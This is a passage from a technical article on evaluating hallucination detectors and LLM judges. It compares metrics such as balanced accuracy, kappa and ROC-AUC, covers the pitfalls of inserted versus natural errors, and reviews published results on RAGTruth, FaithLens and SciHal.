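This factor, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the metric with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the largest share of the difference. In the 200-answer example, J is 0.29 if all errors count. A drop of 10 points in the bot's error rate would therefore appear as a drop of 2.9 points if the mix of errors stayed the same.

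Balanced accuracy can lead you to choose the wrong metric for blocking answers. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a policy. Judge A catches 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and judge B catches 47 with 69 false alarms. A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), but B has higher F1 and plain accuracy. Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare models. But A raises 64 more false alarms than B while catching 16 more violations, so a shop whose staff must read every flagged answer might reasonably prefer B.

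ROC-AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUC) is the chance that the metric ranks a random correct answer above a random faulty one. Like balanced accuracy, AUC doesn't change when errors become rarer, so it can hide low precision. It also doesn't measure whether the threshold in use is a good one, so a metric can rank answers almost perfectly and still pass every faulty one.

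The drop in κ from 0.83 to 0.40 shows why Collot and colleagues advise against using κ to choose judges. But a low κ can reveal that a metric with high raw agreement is useless. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 102 of 105 responses by calling them all faithful. It missed all three inaccurate ones, and its κ is 0. Three errors are too few to measure recall, since the Wilson interval for 0 out of 3 runs from 0 to 0.56. κ also doesn't show whether a metric's mistakes are false alarms or missed errors, so it should always be reported with the counts of each.

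Some studies instead calculate correlation across systems, comparing each system's average score on the metric with its error rate according to people. Laban and colleagues note that correlation needs no threshold and works with graded human ratings. But suppose people find errors in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of four systems' answers, and the metric flags 3%, 6%, 9% and 12%. The correlation is perfect, although the metric finds at most 30% of the errors and may be flagging the wrong answers. With only four systems, a high correlation could also be luck. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation with human scores only as a first filter, then compares the remaining judges by κ.

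### Correcting a reported error rate

The test results can also correct the error rate that a metric reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978, which for error rates becomes:

> real error rate = (flagged share - false-alarm rate) / (recall - false-alarm rate)

In the 200-answer example, the metric flags 19.5% of answers, but the formula corrects this to (0.195 - 0.05)/(0.34 - 0.05) = 0.50, the rate that people found. The correction needs many human labels. In one case Lee and colleagues calculate, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled answers, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of others.

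For a contradiction metric, the correction fails when the mix of errors changes. Suppose a new version of the bot still makes errors in half its answers, but all the errors are now unsupported claims. The metric now catches only 10% of the errors and flags 7.5% of all answers. With the old recall of 0.34, the formula gives an error rate of 9% instead of 50%.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the judge Mistral Large on biology questions. Its J was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with a single set of test results can make the better model look worse, and the confidence interval can seem to confirm the wrong ranking. Each model therefore needs its own labelled sample, at least until tests show that the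 judge's error rates are similar across the models.

### Common faults

Many test sets contain errors inserted into correct answers. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label, whereas an inserted error comes with its label. But the person or program making the edits also decides the mix of errors. Changing "$5" to "free" creates a contradiction, so a test set built from such edits contains few unsupported claims and makes a contradiction metric look more accurate than it is.

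In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that results on artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones. They also describe a method between the two, in which a model answers questions without the text it needs. The model makes these errors itself, but withholding the text makes unsupported claims more common than usual.

A small sample of real errors can't establish whether artificial errors are realistic. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false citations, found no clear difference between real and artificial errors in simple features such as title length for six of nine error types. It does not claim that the two are equivalent, because it had only about 5 to 20 real examples per type.

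Another fault is tuning the threshold on the test answers, as happened with SummaC's zero-shot version. Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect for BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. On answers by Llama-3-8B, its κ was 0.39 with the best threshold for the test answers and 0.32 with cross-validation. On answers by Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.49 either way. Tuning a single threshold can inflate the score only so much, but a developer who tries fifty prompts on the test answers and reports the best can inflate it much more.

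Labels from a model related to the judge can hide mistakes the two models share. If both miss the same 20 of 100 errors, the judge's recall appears to be 100%, while human labels would show 80%. Such overlap is common. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, and they overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own family.

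*Preference Leakage* (2025) measured a related bias, in which judges favour models trained on text from the judge or a related model. The bias averaged 23.6% when the same model wrote the training text and did the judging, 8.9% for two models in the same series, and 2.8% for different series in the same family. Using another company's model for the labels should reduce this bias, but measuring what remains requires human labels.

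If one "hallucinated" label covers every type of error, the shop can't calculate recall for each type. To fix such a dataset, people need to relabel only the faulty answers, which is half the work in the 200-answer example. Belikova and Rykov also describe ANAH, a benchmark with a separate label for sentences that contain no checkable fact. That label would suit the bot's greetings.

Finally, test results apply only to the version of the judge that was tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared successive versions of judges with everything else unchanged. After an update from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the scores had the same value, so a threshold could separate very few of them.

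Newer versions of a judge model don't always agree better with people. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, agreement with human graders rose when the judge changed from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell with 4.6. Norman and colleagues add that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice.

A reversed scoring direction, like the one in DeepEval, is easier to detect. If the program still treats high scores as bad, ROC-AUC becomes 1 minus its correct value, so 0.92 turns into 0.08. A value far below 0.5 almost always means the direction is wrong.

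The shop should keep its labelled answers and rescore them after every update. This also helps show whether the system or its judge has changed when a monitored score moves, which is the question in *Who Drifted* (2026). If the scores on the stored answers move, the judge or its settings must have changed.

Stored answers can't reveal every problem, though. *PromptOps* (2026) describes "judge drift", in which an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed. If the shop starts selling furniture, customers will ask about delivery slots and assembly, which none of the 200 answers cover. The shop will then need to label a new sample.

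## How the metrics have done in published tests

Early tests of NLI-based checking gave poor results. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke and colleagues (2019) used NLI classifiers to pick the most faithful of several candidate summaries of a news article. With some classifiers, the chosen summaries contained more errors than the summariser's own first choices. *TRUE* (Honovich and colleagues, 2022) compared metrics on 11 datasets and found large NLI models among the best. But *TRUE* reduced all labels to "consistent" and "inconsistent", so its results don't distinguish missed contradictions from missed unsupported claims. Most later tests have the same limitation.

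### Inserted errors and natural ones

Biswas and Vernier compared Datadog's detector, which the company sells, with Lynx and with GPT-4o using the Patronus AI prompt. The published results count contradictions and unsupported claims together.

One of the two test sets, HaluBench, is partly synthetic. Its 14,900 examples take correct answers from existing question-answering benchmarks, and an LLM created the hallucinated answers by altering correct ones. In RAGTruth, by contrast, the models made the errors themselves. All three detectors had a lower F1 score on RAGTruth:

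| Detector | F1 on HaluBench | F1 on RAGTruth | F1 expected on RAGTruth from rarer errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog's method with GPT-4o | 0.844 | 0.810 | 0.80 |
| Lynx (8B) | 0.836 | 0.733 | 0.78 |
| Patronus prompt with GPT-4o | 0.862 | 0.777 | 0.82 |

The last column is a calculation, not a published result, and it assumes that half of HaluBench's answers are hallucinated. Only 35% of RAGTruth's test answers contain a labelled error, and F1 falls when errors become rarer, even if a detector's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. If the assumption about HaluBench is right, rarer errors explain the whole drop in F1 for Datadog's method and about half of it for the other two, which each fell roughly five points further than rarer errors would explain.

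Lynx and GPT-4o lost those points in different ways. Lynx's precision fell by 19 points, while GPT-4o's recall fell by 16.

A later test shows that the gap depends on the type of error. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five decision models, including Jev, with OpenAI's generative model GPT-6 Sol. The researchers work at universities and don't sell any of the models. They gave each model one prompt about claims that contradict known facts and another about fabrications (invented, unverifiable or exaggerated claims).

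Two datasets supplied the answers for both prompts. FAVABench contains answers by ChatGPT and Llama in which people marked the errors. In HADTest, GPT-4o inserted a single error into each faulty answer. This table gives the share of faulty answers that three of the judges missed:

| Judge | Natural contradictions | Inserted contradictions | Natural fabrications | Inserted fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
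| Perplexity's decision model | 28% | 41% | 56% | 8% |
| Jev | 38% | 42% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17% | 28% | 41% | 8% |

All six judges missed a larger share of natural fabrications than of inserted ones. An inserted fabrication can be easy to spot, like the "chromoflare device" that one HADTest answer lists among the great inventions of the 20th century. Most fabrications in FAVABench are subjective or unverifiable statements. GPT-6 Sol caught 54% of answers with these and 71% of answers with invented things. A test set of inserted errors can therefore make a metric look much better at finding unsupported claims than it is.

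Five of the six judges missed a larger share of inserted contradictions than of natural ones. One likely reason is that a natural answer can contain several errors, which gives a judge more chances to notice something wrong. But the two datasets also differ in other ways. With the contradiction prompt, GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged 48% of the correct answers in FAVABench and 12% of those in HADTest, although neither group contained inserted errors.

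### Contradicting the world or a source

Liu and colleagues' contradiction prompt follows the same rule as a contradiction metric. A judge should flag a claim only if reliable evidence shows that it is false, not if it is merely unsupported, uncertain or hard to verify. With this prompt, Perplexity's model reached a balanced accuracy of 78.9%, Jev 75.0% and GPT-6 Sol 81.6%.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the judge would check an answer against a source, because it receives only the answer and the original question. It has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be enough to decide how many countries use the euro, but not what the shop charges for return shipping. If the judge were also given the shop's documents, it would have to compare two texts, a different task that could be easier or harder.

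The test also doesn't show whether the judges followed the rule about unsupported claims. Liu and colleagues excluded answers that contained only fabrications, so a judge could have flagged every fabrication as a contradiction without lowering its score. FAVABench has 83 of these fabrication-only answers, and running the contradiction prompt on them would show how often judges make this mistake.

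The same study also includes a test of 2,675 RAGTruth answers against their sources. Its prompt covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims it doesn't support, so the results again combine the two types.

| Judge | Missed errors | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's decision model | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
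| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 70% | 64.0% | $0.44 |

The first three judges have almost the same balanced accuracy but make very different mistakes. How close they are also depends on which models wrote the answers. On answers by Llama 2, Perplexity's model scored 85% and GPT-6 Sol 78%. On answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Perplexity's model fell to 54%, close to guessing, while GPT-6 Sol scored 80%. Perplexity's model, the cheaper of the two, had trouble with isolated and subtle errors. It caught 96% of answers with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one. It may therefore be less reliable than GPT-6 Sol for checking a bot that runs on a strong model.

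The judges' own confidence is of limited help in spotting their errors. GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its decisions across all the tests, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. The decision models were mostly less overconfident. Liu and colleagues had Jev judge the 20% of RAGTruth answers on which Perplexity's model was least confident. This raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, at about 1% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. They chose the 20% share using the test answers, and choosing it on separate answers gave a balanced accuracy of 84.2%.

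### When the labels miss errors

Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer sets of labels for the same corpus. For RAGTruth++, annotators rechecked 408 answers, and the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. For RAGTruth-Enhance, an LLM judged the whole test set, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 answers where its verdicts differed from the original labels. The resulting labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original ones.

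Several existing detectors miss most of the errors when tested against more complete labels. On RAGTruth++, Vectara's classifier HHEM had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.269, and SelfCheckGPT's recall was 0.143. On RAGTruth-Enhance, recall was 0.608 for HHEM and 0.167 for SelfCheckGPT. Yu and colleagues had to adapt SelfCheckGPT, which normally uses no source, so its figures may not reflect its usual performance. HHEM received each answer as a single text, so it could have missed a small error among many correct claims.

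The researchers' own method, RT4CHART, splits an answer into claims and has an LLM check each one against overlapping parts of the source, then against the whole source. It had a recall of 0.718 and a precision of 0.845 on RAGTruth++, and a recall of 0.920 and a precision of 0.781 on RAGTruth-Enhance. For all these scores, an answer counts as faulty if it contains either type of error. An LLM also selected which labels to review for RAGTruth-Enhance, so that dataset may favour errors that LLMs can find.

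### Rankings that change with the test

A metric that does well on one dataset can be useless on another. Kulkarni and colleagues, from Apple and the University of Southern California, compared six types of metric, none of which they sell. They ran the metrics on text from 37 language models, but compared the scores with human labels on only two of their four datasets: the three-part dialogue dataset Begin, and the question-answering and dialogue parts of HaluEval. The results don't separate contradictions from unsupported claims.

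Critic, an NLI classifier trained on dialogue, had a weighted F1 of 0.83 on one part of Begin but 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues, slightly worse than guessing. Another metric, Q², generates questions from the answer being scored, looks for their answers in the source and uses NLI to compare what it finds with the original answer. Its scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.82, where guessing gives 0.50. These are areas under a precision-recall curve, so they can't be compared directly with the F1 scores. GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three, with a weighted F1 between 0.66 and 0.84.

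The choice of metric could also change which language model looked better. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores for similarity to the source but better scores from Critic and GPT-4.

LLM-AggreFact tests metrics on a wider range of texts by combining 11 datasets, including summaries, RAG answers and meeting transcripts. An audit found that 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and HoVer, a dataset that requires combining several facts, were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests its detector on cleaned versions of both. Contradicted and unverifiable claims share the label "hallucinated".

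FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model that also explains its verdicts, had the highest average score in that comparison. Its macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for faithful and hallucinated claims, was 86.4%. GPT-5.2 followed with 86.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode had 84.4%. MiniCheck, the small fact-checking model, reached 80.7%. Checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

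FaithLens averaged 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12 datasets and FaithLens on four, with one tie. FaithLens had the higher average because of a few large differences, such as 87.2% against 79.8% on one set of meeting summaries. On RAGTruth, the dataset most like the shop's system, GPT-5.2 led by 89.2% to 86.8%. The comparison dates from December 2025, before the GPT-6 models, so it doesn't show which detector is best now.

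Vectara, which sells hallucination detection, publishes a ranking of LLMs by how often they hallucinate and has used HHEM for it since 2023. Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaithJudge, an LLM judge that uses a pool of human-labelled hallucinations as examples. Tamber and colleagues say they built FaithJudge because of the limits of existing detectors, and that it improves the ranking substantially. This is weaker evidence than an independent test because Vectara was testing its own method.

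Researchers at Vectara and several universities built FaithBench (2024), a dataset of summaries by ten LLMs. Its labels separate intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations, and harmless additions from unwanted ones. The researchers chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, and even the best detectors were right only about half the time. When two detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so this result greatly understates their accuracy on ordinary summaries.

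The results in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) are hard to apply elsewhere. The paper tested six detection methods on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The NLI method had an AUC of 0.584 and the LLM judge 0.510, where 0.5 is chance. The NLI score is one minus the probability of entailment, so it measures lack of support rather than contradiction, and the results don't separate contradictions from other errors.

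The judge's AUC was above 0.5 only because Cherif reversed its scores after finding that they ranked answers slightly worse than chance. All the LLMs ran on a single small graphics processor, so the result doesn't show how well a leading model would do as judge. The answers came from three question sets with error rates of 93%, 74% and 2.5%, so a method can score higher on the combined data by recognising which set a question comes from. Within the second set, which contains everyday search queries, the NLI method scored only 0.41.

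### Results for each type of error

None of these tests, including the ones from 2026, reports how often a contradiction-only metric flags an answer whose only errors are unsupported claims. The closest figure comes from SciHal, a 2025 contest in which teams labeled claims as "entailment", "contradiction" or "unverifiable".

Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025) describe the data in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*. They work for the publisher Elsevier, which sells the research assistant Scopus AI but not the detectors in the contest. Scopus AI answered 488 questions using abstracts of scientific papers. The organisers extracted 4,592 claims from the answers and had an LLM insert errors into 65% of them. Subject experts then labelled the claims.

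Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, trained a DeBERTa classifier on the contest data and finished fourth on the public leaderboard. They work for the company MTS AI and report on their own entry. Their error table seems to have its axes the wrong way round, since its counts fit the paper's recall and precision figures only if the rows are the true labels. Read that way, the classifier labelled 360 development claims as follows:

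| True label | Classified as entailment | Classified as contradiction | Classified as unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 106 | 15 | 13 | 134 |
| Contradiction | 17 | 113 | 7 | 137 |
| Unverifiable | 29 | 7 | 53 | 89 |

From these counts we can work out what would happen if the same classifier served as a contradiction metric, which flags only predicted contradictions, or as a support metric, which flags everything except predicted entailment:

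| Claims flagged | Contradiction metric | Support metric |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claims | 113 of 137 (82%) | 120 of 137 (88%) |
| Unverifiable claims | 7 of 89 (8%) | 60 of 89 (67%) |
| All faulty claims | 120 of 226 (53%) | 180 of 226 (80%) |
| Supported claims (false alarms) | 15 of 134 (11%) | 28 of 134 (21%) |

Used as a contradiction metric, the classifier would flag 8% of unverifiable claims, slightly below its rate for supported claims. Those few flags therefore look like ordinary mistakes rather than evidence that it can detect missing support. The 95% interval for the 8% is 4% to 15%, so the small sample is unlikely to explain the low rate. The support metric catches far more of the unverifiable claims but raises almost twice as many false alarms.

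Even the support metric missed 29 of the 89 unverifiable claims, because its classifier labeled them as supported. Galimzianova and colleagues conclude that the classifier tends to default to "supported" when the evidence is uncertain.

The classifier would probably score lower than this on harder claims. Its weighted F1, the average over the three classes, was 0.75 on the development claims but 0.59 on the final test. Elsevier built the final test from claims on which its LLM-based detector had disagreed with an expert. The winning team scored 0.62 on that test.

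Li and colleagues report that the two experts who labelled the disputed half of the data also often disagreed. They gave the same label to 55% of it, with a κ of only 0.297. The first expert agreed with 67% of the second's "entailment" labels, 52% of the "contradiction" labels and 38% of the "unverifiable" labels. A third expert settled the disagreements.

SciHal's "contradiction" label covers direct conflicts, but also claims that leave out an important condition or draw an exaggerated conclusion. For example, a source might say that regular exercise helps the heart when combined with a balanced diet, and a claim might leave out the diet. About 35% of the contradicted claims are in the categories "missing information" and "misinterpretation". Some of these would be unsupported rather than contradicted under the strict definition.

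*Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which combined three fine-tuned classifiers and scored 0.60 on the public half of the test data. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.49 when prompted with fixed definitions of the labels.

Small classifiers may score higher than LLMs without being better at judging the claims. Schopf and colleagues found very similar claims with different labels, especially "contradiction" and "unverifiable". When the source didn't mention something, the LLMs often chose "unverifiable", following the prompt, while the official label was "contradiction". A fine-tuned classifier can learn these labeling patterns from the training data, so it may score well in the contest and still be wrong by a developer's own definition.

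Splitting the claims into smaller parts made the LLM results worse. DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 0.44 because it rejected whole claims over a single unsupported detail that the experts had tolerated.

RT4CHART also gives three labels, and its results show that a detector can flag a faulty answer without recognising the contradiction in it. It flagged 92% of the faulty answers in RAGTruth-Enhance but labelled only 40.9% of the contradiction cases as contradictions. GPT-4o mini, the judge model RT4CHART used, identified 27.5% when given a single prompt about the whole answer. A developer who relied only on RT4CHART's contradiction label would have missed about three in five of the contradicted answers.
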